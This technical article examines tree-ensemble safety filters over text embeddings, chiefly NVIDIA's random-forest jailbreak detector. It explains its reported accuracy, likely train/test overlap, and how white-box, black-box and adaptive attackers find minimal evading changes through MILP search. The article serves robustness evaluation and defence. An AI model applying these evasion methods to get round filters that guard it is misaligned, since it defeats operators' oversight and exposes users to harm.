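# Tree-ensemble safety filters over text embeddings and how easily adaptive attackers evade them

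## Tree ensembles, embeddings and adaptive attackers

A safety filter, or guardrail, is a classifier that receives each prompt before the language model does and either passes it on or blocks it. Companies use filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and against prompt injections, which insert instructions that override those of the application's developer. Many filters are entirely neural networks. Another design uses a neural network only to turn the prompt into a list of numbers, then classifies those numbers with a tree ensemble, which adds up or averages the outputs of many decision trees.

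The standard attacks on neural networks depend on gradients, which decision trees lack. A tree-based filter might therefore be harder to fool, or it might be just as easy to fool with methods that do not need gradients.

### From prompt to verdict

The filter first runs a prompt through an encoder, a neural network that turns text of any length into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) of fixed length. This vector is the prompt's embedding. The three encoders tested in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (Ayub and Majumdar, 2024) produce 384, 1,024 and 1,536 numbers per prompt. An individual number need not correspond to anything a person could name. The encoder's training determines what the numbers capture. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2024) gives the examples of training that pulls the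 vectors of similar texts close together and training that puts questions near their answers.

From here on, the filter uses only the vector. Ayub and Majumdar put each embedding in a row of a table, with its 1,536 numbers in separate columns as features. They added a column that marked the prompt as malicious or benign, then trained ordinary classifiers on the table. They used a ready-made encoder and did not train it further.

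A decision tree is a series of tests that each compare one feature with a fixed threshold. *Decision Trees*, a guide in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, shows a small tree that sorts iris flowers by species. The tree assigns a flower to the first species if its petal is at most 0.80 cm wide, to the second if the petal is wider than that but at most 1.75 cm, and to the third otherwise. In a filter, a test would look more like "feature 212 is at most 0.031", and each end point of the tree, called a leaf, would hold the share of harmful prompts among the training examples that landed there.

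To grow a tree, the training algorithm starts with all the examples in one group. It tries every feature with every threshold midway between two neighbouring values, and keeps the test that leaves the two resulting groups purest. A common measure is the Gini impurity, which equals 2p(1 − p) for a group with a share p of harmful prompts. It is zero if the group is all of one kind and one half for an even mix. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each group until it reaches a stopping rule, such as a maximum depth.

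Single trees are unstable, since a small change in the training data can produce a quite different tree, so practitioners combine many of them. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the random forest, which grows its trees separately and uses randomness to make them differ. In the usual method, described in scikit-learn's *Ensembles* guide, each tree trains on its own random sample of the training examples, drawn with replacement, and each split considers only a random subset of the features. The subset size is typically the square root of the total, or 27 features for a 768-number embedding. The forest then averages the trees' probabilities. Breiman showed that a forest's error depends on how strong the individual trees are and how closely they are correlated, and the random choices reduce that correlation.

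Boosting trains trees one after another, fitting each to the errors that remain in the sum of the earlier trees. The final score is F(x) = h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h_M(x), where h_m(x) is the value of the leaf that input x reaches in tree m, and a standard formula converts the score into a probability. The method is usually called gradient boosting because the training algorithm fits each new tree using a gradient, which measures how the training error changes with the model's score. The name can mislead because this gradient doesn't measure how the score changes with the input.

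Forests and boosted models tend to have different shapes. When Galinkin and Sablotny tuned their jailbreak detector, the best forest had 100 trees up to 20 tests deep, while the best boosted model had 2,048 trees only two tests deep. An attacker can still treat them as the same kind of object. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) write both as a sum of leaf values that the classifier compares with a threshold. Forests fit this form because an average is a sum divided by the number of trees. The filter blocks a prompt if the sum is above the threshold and otherwise lets it through.

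### A score made of steps

A toy filter shows what such a sum looks like. Let the embedding have just two features, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and let the filter block whatever scores above zero. The first tree gives 2 if a is above 0.6, 0 if a is above 0.5 but at most 0.6, and −2 if a is at most 0.5. The second gives 1 if b is above 0.5 and −1 otherwise. The scores then form six rectangles:

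| | a ≤ 0.5 | 0.5 < a ≤ 0.6 | a > 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b > 0.5** | −1, pass | 1, block | 3, block |
| **b ≤ 0.5** | −3, pass | −1, pass | 1, block |

A tree ensemble's score is constant within box-shaped regions of the embedding space and jumps at their edges. If the trees test a feature against K different thresholds, those thresholds divide the feature's range into K + 1 intervals, and Kantchelian and colleagues point out that every value within an interval leads to the same prediction. Combining the intervals across all features produces the boxes. A tree two tests deep contains at most three thresholds, so 2,048 such trees contain at most 6,144, an average of eight for each feature of a 768-number embedding. If the thresholds are spread evenly, each feature has nine intervals, which gives roughly 10⁷³³ boxes, far too many to inspect one by one.

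The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one per input. Each slope measures how fast the output rises when that input rises and the others stay fixed. Neural networks are smooth enough to have useful slopes almost everywhere, and a single backward pass computes them all. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the gradient in a one-step attack. They computed the slope of the network's error with respect to each pixel of an image, then moved every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raised the error, giving x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient). With ε at a quarter of the brightness scale, one neural network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the handwritten digits they altered this way. In a linear model with n features and weights of average size m, changing every feature by ε in this way shifts the output by εmn,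 which grows with the number of features even though none moves by more than ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a refinement that takes several smaller steps and gets better results.

The same formula leaves the input to a tree ensemble unchanged. The slope is zero inside every box and undefined at the walls, and the sign of zero is zero, so x′ equals x. The encoder in front of the trees has gradients, but the slope of the whole filter is the encoder's slope multiplied by the trees' slope, so it is zero too. The experiments in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) went against the belief that trees are more robust than neural networks, which the paper remarks people might form because of this lack of smoothness.

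The toy filter shows why the inference is shaky. Take a harmful prompt with the embedding a = 0.8, b = 0.7, which scores 3. Changing either feature by 0.01, or even by 0.1, leaves the score unchanged. Yet lowering both by 0.2, to a = 0.6, b = 0.5, gets the prompt through the filter. The gradient is zero at the original point because the score is constant around it, and this gives no information about how far away the score changes.

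### Evasion and its distance

Evasion means changing an input that the filter would block so that the filter passes it. Kantchelian and colleagues state this as an optimisation problem: given an input x, find the x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) while changing the classifier's decision. That minimum is the evasion distance of x. For a safety filter, the change that matters is from block to pass, since an attacker gains little by getting a harmless prompt blocked.

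The answer depends on the distance d, and four are in common use. L0 counts the features that change, by whatever amount. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes. L2 is the straight-line length of the move, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any one feature. From the prompt at a = 0.8, b = 0.7 there are two sensible ways out of the blocked region, and the measures disagree about which is shorter:

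| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower a to 0.5, leave b alone | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Lower a to 0.6 and b to 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.2 |

The shorter route to evasion under L0 and L1 is to change one feature a lot, while under L2 and L-infinity it is to change both features a little. An evasion distance of 0.2 therefore means little unless the measure is known, and a filter hardened against one kind of change may still be vulnerable to another.

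The gap between the measures widens with the number of features. A change of 0.01 to each of 768 features has an L-infinity size of 0.01, an L2 size of about 0.28 and an L1 size of 7.68. Many encoders scale every embedding to an L2 length of 1, which makes a typical feature about 0.036 in size. A change with an L-infinity size of only 0.01 can then move the embedding by more than a quarter of its length.

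Researchers measure a classifier's overall robustness by summarising results over many inputs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give two common measures, the average or median evasion distance and the average loss when an adversary makes the worst change within a fixed budget. They also warn that such measures usually assume an attacker who can set the input features directly, which is true of pixels but doubtful for language. Someone attacking a prompt filter chooses the words, but the encoder determines the embedding that the filter classifies.

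### What the attacker has

Attackers differ in what they know and what they can see. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system. For a tree-based filter, that means knowing the encoder and every threshold and leaf value. The attacker can then compute any text's score offline and read directly from the trees the boundaries of the boxes that divide the embedding space.

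A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Sometimes the output is a score, such as a 0.83 probability that the prompt is a jailbreak, and the attacker can see whether new wording lowers it. More often it is only a yes or no. A chatbot user may get even less information, because a block by the filter can look much like a refusal by the model behind it. A yes-or-no answer is still enough for some attacks, and NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

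An attacker may also prepare most of an attack without querying the filter. They train a surrogate model to imitate the filter, find inputs that evade the surrogate, and then try those inputs on the filter itself. NIST notes that different models often learn overlapping decision boundaries, which helps such attacks transfer. Much of the material for imitating an embedding filter is public. Galinkin and Sablotny, for example, tested four encoders that are all available for download, and they took nearly all their training prompts from collections that other people had already published. An attacker who guesses the encoder correctly knows the features and has only the trees to reconstruct, an intermediate level of knowledge that NIST calls gray-box.

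An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack against it, using whatever access is available. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against less informed attackers to be of very limited use, because existing attacks were tuned on existing defences and may fail on a new one for trivial reasons. They start from Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century, and assume that the attacker knows how the system works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. The thresholds of a deployed forest meet these conditions poorly, because replacing them means retraining and every answer the filter gives reveals something about where they lie.

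### Robust or merely obscure

These definitions allow a test that does not depend on the choice of attack. A filter is robust if evading inputs are far from the original input, or do not exist, even when the attacker knows everything about the filter. It is merely obscure if evading inputs are nearby but hard to find. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) applies the same standard to trees, judging an ensemble by the smallest evasion distance that the strongest white-box attacker can find. If a change of 0.2 per feature counts as small, the toy filter fails this test for the prompt at a = 0.8, b = 0.7, even if gradient attacks never find an evading input.

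Slowing an attack down does not make a defence more robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) illustrates this with two equally robust defences, one that takes a second to evade and one that takes ten. Delay can still help an operator, since an attacker who needs thousands of queries may lose the account before finishing. But the delay lasts only until somebody writes a faster search, and many people can reuse one successful attack. For example, the "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks that Galinkin and Sablotny mention spread widely on forums such as Reddit, where anyone could copy one without doing any search.

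## NVIDIA's random-forest jailbreak filter and others like it

NemoGuard JailbreakDetect is a jailbreak filter that NVIDIA released in January 2025. It implements research by Galinkin and Sablotny, who worked at the company. NVIDIA has published the method and the trained random forest, so outsiders can examine the filter closely.

### Design and current status

The filter uses the encoder snowflake-arctic-embed-m-long, which accepts up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces 768 numbers. Galinkin and Sablotny did not train the encoder further. The encoder's numbers go to a random forest of 100 trees, each at most 20 tests deep. NVIDIA's model card, *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, describes the filter's output as a yes-or-no label with a score. In NVIDIA's example, the input "hello this is a test" gets the label "false" and a score of about −0.99.

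The forest is small, with a repository of 4.82 MB according to the download page for NVIDIA's *NemoGuard-JailbreakDetect*. Each tree has fewer than 14,000 leaves, since the forest was trained on fewer than 14,000 examples and a tree can't have more leaves than training examples. A depth of 20 tests would otherwise allow about a million. Because the forest and the encoder are both public, anyone attacking an unmodified copy of the filter has white-box access to it.

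NVIDIA no longer supports the container that bundles the forest with the encoder. It last updated the container in August 2025, and by the end of November 2026 the container's page, NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect* (2025), carried an "End of Support" notice. NeMo Guardrails, the company's open-source library for adding filters to language-model applications, still uses the forest. In October 2026 the library's documentation, NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, listed it as the only model-based jailbreak detector available and warned that prompts pass unchecked if the detector is down.

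The library's other two jailbreak checks are rules based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. One divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and blocks high values. In NVIDIA's data it caught 31 per cent of jailbreaks and blocked 7.4 per cent of harmless prompts. The other looks for garbled text at the start or end of a prompt. It caught 49 of 50 prompts from an automated attack that adds such text, though NVIDIA had used the same 50 prompts to set its threshold. The two rules therefore miss most jailbreaks in fluent English, leaving only the random forest to detect them.

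### Why the designers chose a forest

Galinkin and Sablotny compared tree ensembles with two alternatives. The first was vector search, which some open-source filters already used. It stores the embeddings of known jailbreaks and known harmless prompts, finds those nearest to a new prompt, and labels the new prompt by a vote among them. The second was a small neural network trained on the embeddings, the best version of which had six layers of 32 units.

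They ranked the candidates by F1, which combines precision (the share of blocked prompts that are jailbreaks) with recall (the share of jailbreaks that the filter blocks). If a filter blocks TP jailbreaks, misses FN and wrongly blocks FP harmless prompts, then F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which equals 1 for a perfect filter.

The Snowflake forest averaged 0.974 in five-fold cross-validation, which tests on a different fifth of the data each time and trains on the rest. The best neural network averaged 0.823 and the best vector search 0.793. Forests also did best with two of the other three encoders, but the neural network did better with NV-Embed, which produces 4,096 numbers per prompt. Galinkin and Sablotny suggest that the length of NV-Embed's embeddings or its origin in a general-purpose language model might explain this.

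The forest's lead nearly disappeared on a separate test set:

| Detector | F1 | Harmless prompts blocked | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, Snowflake encoder | 0.833 | 0.92% | 21.9% |
| Neural network, NV-Embed encoder | 0.824 | 2.36% | 13.1% |
| Vector search, NV-Embed encoder | 0.793 | 3.13% | 12.0% |

The forest was chosen because it blocked fewer harmless prompts, although it missed more jailbreaks than either rival. A stricter threshold might have moved the neural network towards the same balance. Licensing also mattered, because NV-Embed's licence rules out commercial use and Snowflake's does not. Galinkin and Sablotny add that retraining a forest as jailbreaks change takes little compute, because the encoder stays the same. The choice did not take resistance to evasion into account.

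### Accuracy on three test sets

Galinkin and Sablotny then compared the forest with other public filters on three sets of prompts. The first was their own test set, a fifth of the data they collected. The second, ToxicChat, contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, a small share of them jailbreaks. The third, JailbreakHub, contains prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord and similar sites. The strongest of the other filters was PromptGuard, a neural network that Meta trained to detect jailbreaks.

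| Test set | Filter | F1 | Harmless prompts blocked | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own test set | Forest | 0.833 | 0.92% | 21.9% |
| | PromptGuard | 0.452 | 19.7% | 12.2% |
| ToxicChat | Forest | 0.283 | 0.24% | 81.3% |
| | PromptGuard | 0.529 | 2.0% | 18.7% |
| JailbreakHub | Forest | 0.960 | 0.42% | 4.35% |
| | PromptGuard | 0.303 | 50.7% | 4.5% |

The last two columns give the false positive and false negative rates. The forest's false positive rate was below 1 per cent on all three sets, but its false negative rate ranged from 4 to 81 per cent. The ToxicChat percentages are consistent with a set of 91 jailbreaks, of which the forest caught 17 and PromptGuard caught 74. Galinkin and Sablotny thought there were slightly fewer real jailbreaks than the labels indicated, but that can't explain a gap this large.

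A false positive rate of 0.42 per cent means the filter blocks 4,200 of every million harmless prompts. That estimate rests on only 24 errors, so the true rate for prompts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,700 to 6,200 per million. The rate on the paper's own test set was higher, at 9,200 per million. Jailbreaks are also much rarer in most applications than in JailbreakHub, where they make up a tenth of the prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, a filter with the JailbreakHub error rates would catch about 957 of the 1,000 jailbreaks in a million prompts and block about 4,200 harmless prompts. Roughly four in five blocked prompts would then be harmless.

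NVIDIA states on the model card that false positives and false negatives occur on less than 1 per cent of evaluated examples. This is correct for the JailbreakHub prompts as a whole, on which the filter made 53 errors in 6,387, or 0.8 per cent. Readers could easily mistake this figure for the share of jailbreaks the filter missed, which was 4.35 per cent.

### Overlap between training and test data

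The JailbreakHub result is much better than the other two, probably because many of the test prompts were also in the forest's training data. Both the test set and most of the training data come from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The error rates for JailbreakHub are consistent with a test set of 666 jailbreaks and 5,721 harmless prompts, the counts in the first version of the collection, which Shen and colleagues later extended to 15,140. Galinkin and Sablotny removed duplicates within their own data but do not report checking it against JailbreakHub.

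The reported miss rate of 4.35 per cent is about what such an overlap would produce. Galinkin and Sablotny trained the forest on 80 per cent of their data. Suppose that their full dataset included all of JailbreakHub, and that the forest recognised every jailbreak it had trained on and missed 21.9 per cent of the others, as it did on their test set. It would then miss a fifth of 21.9 per cent, or 4.4 per cent, of the jailbreaks in JailbreakHub. The false positives fit less well, since the same reasoning predicts a rate of 0.18 per cent and the reported rate is 0.42 per cent.

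One result is hard to reconcile with this explanation. A second forest, trained on the same prompts with a different encoder, wrongly blocked 14.3 per cent of the harmless JailbreakHub prompts, compared with 0.86 per cent on the authors' test set. A forest that had memorised most of those prompts should have blocked far fewer of them. Comparing the two lists of prompts would settle the question.

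The model card and the paper list different training data. The paper lists Shen and colleagues' collection and a public set of 1,306 prompts from a user called jackhhao, plus 126 jailbreaks generated with garak, a tool for testing language models. The card also includes the jackhhao set and mentions garak, but its other two sources are AdvBench, with 520 jailbreaks, and "Wildjailbreak", with 666 jailbreaks and 5,721 harmless prompts. The real WildJailbreak is far larger, since Qiu and Li (2026) took 60,000 prompts from it for *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*. The card's "Wildjailbreak" counts match JailbreakHub exactly, so NVIDIA has probably listed the test set as training data under the wrong name. The card and the paper report the same JailbreakHub scores to four decimal places, which suggests that both describe the same forest.

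Some of the training labels may also be wrong. The paper counts 15,140 harmless prompts from Shen and colleagues in addition to the 1,405 jailbreaks, but 15,140 is the total including jailbreaks, so only 13,735 were harmless. Adding 640 from the jackhhao set gives at most 14,375 harmless prompts, yet the paper reports 15,505 after removing duplicates. One possible explanation is that about a thousand jailbreaks were also included in the data labelled as harmless.

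Later researchers have nevertheless cited the score at face value. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) warn that contaminated benchmarks inflate results in this field, yet they cite the filter's F1 of 0.9601 as evidence that simple classifiers can compete with large neural networks. The filter's score on its own test set, 0.833, is a safer estimate for prompts like those in the training data. On ToxicChat, the only one of the three sets from a different source, the filter missed four in five jailbreaks.

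### Other filters that classify embeddings

Ayub and Majumdar tried the same method on prompt injection, using 467,057 prompts, 23.5 per cent of them malicious. They compared random forests and boosted trees with logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Their main measure was AUC, usually read as the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one; guessing gives 0.5. With the best encoder, the forest reached 0.764, boosted trees 0.726 and logistic regression 0.637, and the order was the same with the other two encoders.

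The forest also had a higher AUC than four neural detectors, the best of which reached 0.594. The F1 scores are much less informative. One of those detectors had an AUC of 0.500, no better than guessing, but an F1 of 0.860, almost equal to the forest's 0.868. Its precision of 0.762 would be impossible for a guessing detector if malicious prompts were the positive class, since they made up less than a quarter of the data. The precision makes sense if harmless prompts were the positive class, but then a filter that blocked nothing would have an F1 of 0.867.

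Trees did worse in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025), which used Shen and colleagues' prompts. The study compared several detectors over 30 random splits of the data. Some used embeddings from BERT, a neural network for processing text, and others used word frequencies. One detector was BERT itself, with the whole network fine-tuned to recognise jailbreaks.

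| Features | Classifier | Jailbreaks missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | BERT | 1.7% | 0.997 |
| Word frequencies | Extra Trees | 4.2% | 0.986 |
| BERT embeddings | Logistic regression | 18.9% | 0.912 |
| BERT embeddings | Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 21.5% | 0.906 |
| BERT embeddings | Extra Trees | 26.7% | 0.904 |

Extra Trees is similar to a random forest but picks its thresholds more randomly. It did well with word frequencies and poorly with BERT embeddings, so the features mattered more than the classifier. Hawkins and colleagues enlarged their data by translating prompts into Spanish and back and by swapping in synonyms. If reworded copies of the same prompt were in both the training and the test data, all these figures are too favourable.

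Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) also found little difference between a random forest and logistic regression in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*. They replaced the embedding with four scores, such as how professional and how medically relevant a message was. On 281 test prompts, the forest reached an F1 of 0.781 and logistic regression 0.770, a gap of only a few prompts. Qiu and Li tested no trees. Their baseline was Galinkin and Sablotny's method with logistic regression in place of the forest. They replaced that classifier with a simple rule that compares a prompt's distance to typical harmful and harmless embeddings, and the AUC never fell more than 0.017 below the baseline on four benchmarks. Fine-tuning the encoder had a much larger effect, raising the rule's accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points.

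Trees don't save much time either. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) pairs a small public encoder with various classifiers. The encoder takes 35.3 milliseconds per prompt, to which boosted trees add 2.3 milliseconds and logistic regression adds 2.7. Another kind of boosted trees had the highest recall among the classifiers, at 95.9 per cent.

Most of these results come from test prompts that resemble the training prompts, and performance can drop sharply on prompts from a new source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measures this drop by holding out one whole dataset at a time from a collection of 18. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than this method did. The classifiers were linear and used a language model's internal activations, so the size of the drop may differ for trees. The ranking of detectors can also change on new data. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*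 (2026), fine-tuned neural networks performed best on familiar data, but simple word-frequency models came first on one of the unfamiliar sets.

Galinkin and Sablotny did not test the filter against an attacker who adapts to it, which is an even harder test. The JailbreakHub prompts date from 2023 or earlier, more than a year before NVIDIA released the forest, and their writers were trying to get past the safety training of ChatGPT and similar models. Galinkin and Sablotny cite earlier research in which adaptive attacks broke every defence examined. Other researchers have since attacked the filter directly, and their results differ from what the ordinary accuracy figures would suggest.

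## Finding the smallest evading change exactly

When an attack on a tree ensemble fails, the trees may be robust or the attack may simply be weak. Computing the evasion distance exactly distinguishes the two, because it finds the nearest evading input and proves that no other is closer. Kantchelian and colleagues developed a method for doing this with both boosted trees and random forests. Their attacker has white-box access and sets the features directly, so for a prompt filter the method covers the trees but not the encoder that produces the embeddings.

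Kantchelian and colleagues turned the search into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). A MILP minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities, and some of the variables must be whole numbers, in this case 0 or 1. They solved it with Gurobi, a fast, general-purpose commercial solver.

### A filter with three trees

For a filter with three trees and two features, a and b, we can find the smallest evading change by hand. The filter blocks an input if the sum of the trees' values is positive.

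| Tree | Gives −1 if | Otherwise gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a < 0.50 | +1 |
| 2 | b < 0.40 | +1 |
| 3 | a < 0.58 and b < 0.30 | +1 |

The attacker starts from a blocked prompt with a = 0.60 and b = 0.45. All three trees give +1, for a sum of 3. Flipping one tree to −1 lowers the sum to 1, which the filter still blocks, so the attacker must flip at least two.

Flipping tree 1 requires lowering a by 0.10, and flipping tree 2 requires lowering b by 0.05. Flipping tree 3 requires lowering a by 0.02 and b by 0.15. This puts b below 0.30, which is also below tree 2's threshold of 0.40, so flipping tree 3 also flips tree 2. An attacker who flips trees 1 and 3 therefore flips all three.

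| Trees the attacker aims for | Required values | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | a < 0.50, b < 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 2 and 3 | a < 0.58, b < 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 and 3 (2 flips too) | a < 0.50, b < 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Trees 1 and 2 are the pair that requires the smallest change, with an L-infinity distance of 0.10 and an L1 distance of 0.15. The attacker can approach these distances but not reach them, because tree 1 still outputs +1 at exactly a = 0.50. The L0 distance is 2 for every pair, because changing only one feature never gets the prompt through.

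The threshold nearest to the input, a = 0.58, is 0.02 away, but crossing it has no effect unless b also falls below 0.30. In an ensemble of a thousand trees, many thresholds depend on each other like this, and there are too many combinations to list.

### The same search as a MILP

The MILP starts with a yes/no variable for each threshold test. The three trees contain four different tests, so there are four variables, all equal to 0 at the original input.

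| Variable | Equals 1 if |
|---|---|
| p | a < 0.50 |
| q | a < 0.58 |
| r | b < 0.30 |
| s | b < 0.40 |

If the same test occurs in several trees, those trees share one variable for it. The program links the trees this way because an attacker who moves a feature past a threshold changes the result of that test in every tree that uses it.

Any number below 0.50 is also below 0.58, so no input can have p = 1 and q = 0. The constraints p ≤ q and r ≤ s rule out such impossible combinations, reducing the 16 combinations of four yes/no answers to nine, one for each box into which the thresholds divide the plane. For a feature with K thresholds, constraints of this kind reduce 2ᴷ combinations to K + 1. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses the same variables and ordering to count the regions of the input space where changing chosen features alters a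 model's output.

The next variables represent leaves. A leaf's variable is 1 if the input lands in that leaf and 0 if it does not, and exactly one leaf in each tree must be active. Trees 1 and 2 have one test each, so their leaves need no new symbols: the −1 leaf of tree 1 is active if p = 1, and the −1 leaf of tree 2 if s = 1. Tree 3 has three leaves, assuming that it tests a first:

| Variable | Leaf reached if | Value of leaf |
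|---|---|---|
| u | a < 0.58 and b < 0.30 | −1 |
| v | a < 0.58 and b ≥ 0.30 | +1 |
| w | a ≥ 0.58 | +1 |

Four constraints tie these leaves to the tests. Exactly one leaf is active, so u + v + w = 1. The first test sends an input to u or v exactly when a is below 0.58, so u + v = q. The second test gives u ≤ r and v ≤ 1 − r. If q and r are both 1, for example, v and w must be 0, so u is 1. The solver only needs to restrict the test variables to whole numbers, because the constraints then force every leaf variable to be 0 or 1.

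Another constraint requires the total score to be at most zero, so that the filter passes the input. Tree 1 contributes 1 − 2p, which is +1 before the flip and −1 after it. Trees 2 and 3 likewise contribute 1 − 2s and 1 − 2u. The total is 3 − 2(p + s + u), so the constraint becomes p + s + u ≥ 1.5. Since the variables are whole numbers, at least two of them must be 1, which means at least two trees must flip. In a trained ensemble, the leaves have many different values, so the constraint uses a weighted sum of all the leaf variables rather than a count.

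What remains is the distance, which has to be a weighted sum of the test variables for the program to stay linear. Feature a can stay where it is at no cost, drop just below 0.58 for 0.02, or drop just below 0.50 for 0.10. Its cost is therefore 0.02q + 0.08p, with each weight equal to the extra distance needed to cross one more threshold. The cost of changing b is 0.05s + 0.10r. For a threshold above the input, crossing it turns the variable from 1 to 0, so the weight goes on one minus the variable. The complete program for the L1 distance is:

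- minimise 0.08p + 0.02q + 0.10r + 0.05s
- with p ≤ q and r ≤ s
- with u + v + w = 1, u + v = q, u ≤ r and v ≤ 1 − r
- with p + s + u ≥ 1.5
- with p, q, r and s each 0 or 1, and u, v and w at least 0.

The solution is p = q = s = 1 and r = 0, with an objective value of 0.15. It restricts a to values below 0.50 and b to values between 0.30 and 0.40, and the attacker still has to choose a point in this box. Kantchelian and colleagues keep a margin of 0.0001 from the edge, which here gives a = 0.4999 and b = 0.3999.

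Other distances only change the objective. For L0, the objective is q + s, since a feature counts as changed once it crosses its nearest threshold. For L2, the weights come from squared distances, so feature a contributes 0.0004q + 0.0096p, and the attacker takes the square root at the end. In an early draft of the paper, Kantchelian and colleagues minimised a quadratic expression for L2 instead, and the solver hit its one-hour limit every time. For L-infinity, the program needs one more variable, m, which must be at least as large as the change to each feature. Minimising m then minimises the largest change to any feature.

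### How a solver proves that no smaller change exists

With nine boxes, trying each one would be quickest. MILP solvers use branch and bound, which also works for larger problems. The solver first drops the requirement that variables be whole numbers, which leaves an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. Removing a requirement cannot raise the minimum, so the result is a lower bound on the true distance.

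In the example, the relaxed program has a minimum of 0.10. It reaches this by flipping tree 2 fully and tree 1 by half, with p = 0.5, which corresponds to no real input. The solver then splits the problem into the case p = 1 and the case p = 0 and treats each separately:

- If p = 1, the lower bound is 0.125, with tree 2 half flipped. Setting s = 1 gives a real solution at 0.15, and setting s = 0 leaves no solution.
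- If p = 0, the lower bound is 0.11. Setting r = 0 leaves no solution, and setting r = 1 raises the lower bound to 0.16.

Any evading change in the second case must be at least 0.16, and the solver has already found one of 0.15. It therefore discards the second case without computing the actual minimum there, which is 0.17. This proves that 0.15 is the smallest evading change overall. The time needed to solve a large problem depends mostly on how early the bounds allow the solver to discard cases.

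The MILP stays manageable in size because it needs only about one variable for each test and each leaf. An ensemble of 1,000 trees, each at most four tests deep, has at most 15,000 tests and 16,000 leaves. Kantchelian and colleagues reported that solving took between a few seconds and 30 minutes per input for a model of this size.

### Evasion is NP-complete

No known method is fast for every tree ensemble, and probably none exists. Kantchelian and colleagues showed this by proving that evasion is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard problem in the theory of computation. A 3-SAT problem is a set of clauses, each with three parts joined by "or", such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause hold.

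The proof builds a tree ensemble with one tree for each clause. Each feature stands for one variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The tree for the clause above tests x₁ first and outputs 1 if x₁ is true. Otherwise it tests x₂ and outputs 1 if x₂ is false. If x₂ is true, it tests x₃ and outputs 1 if x₃ is true and 0 if not. The tree is three tests deep and outputs 1 exactly when its clause holds.

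The ensemble has one tree per clause, and the filter passes an input only if the trees' outputs sum to the number of clauses. The search starts from the input in which every variable is false. If the filter passes this input, it solves the 3-SAT problem. If the filter blocks it, an evading input exists exactly when some other assignment satisfies every clause. A fast method for finding evading inputs in every tree ensemble would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem fast.

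The construction sets no limit on distance, so even deciding whether an evading input exists is NP-hard. Checking a proposed input is easy, since it only requires running the input through the trees and measuring its distance from the original. The yes/no problem is therefore NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, which most experts doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

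Finding the smallest evading change is difficult only when trees are combined. In a single tree, each leaf corresponds to one box, so an attacker can measure the distance to every box with the desired label and pick the nearest. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of this method that takes time proportional to the size of the tree. With K trees of n leaves each, there are up to nᴷ combinations of leaves to consider. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding the smallest number of features that must change (the L0 distance) remains NP-complete even if every tree is tiny, but takes only polynomial time if the number of trees is small and fixed.

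The choice of distance can also affect how hard the search is. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies ensembles whose trees contain just one test each. Under L-infinity, changing one feature doesn't reduce the change allowed in another, so the attacker can choose the best value for each feature separately. Under L0, the attacker works out how far each feature could lower the score and changes those with the largest effect. Both calculations are fast. Under L1 and L2, all the features share one limit on total change, so the attacker has to solve the knapsack problem. That problem is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, and it is NP-complete. For ordinary ensembles of deeper trees, the attacker's problem is NP-complete under all four distances.

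### Worst-case hardness does not protect a trained model

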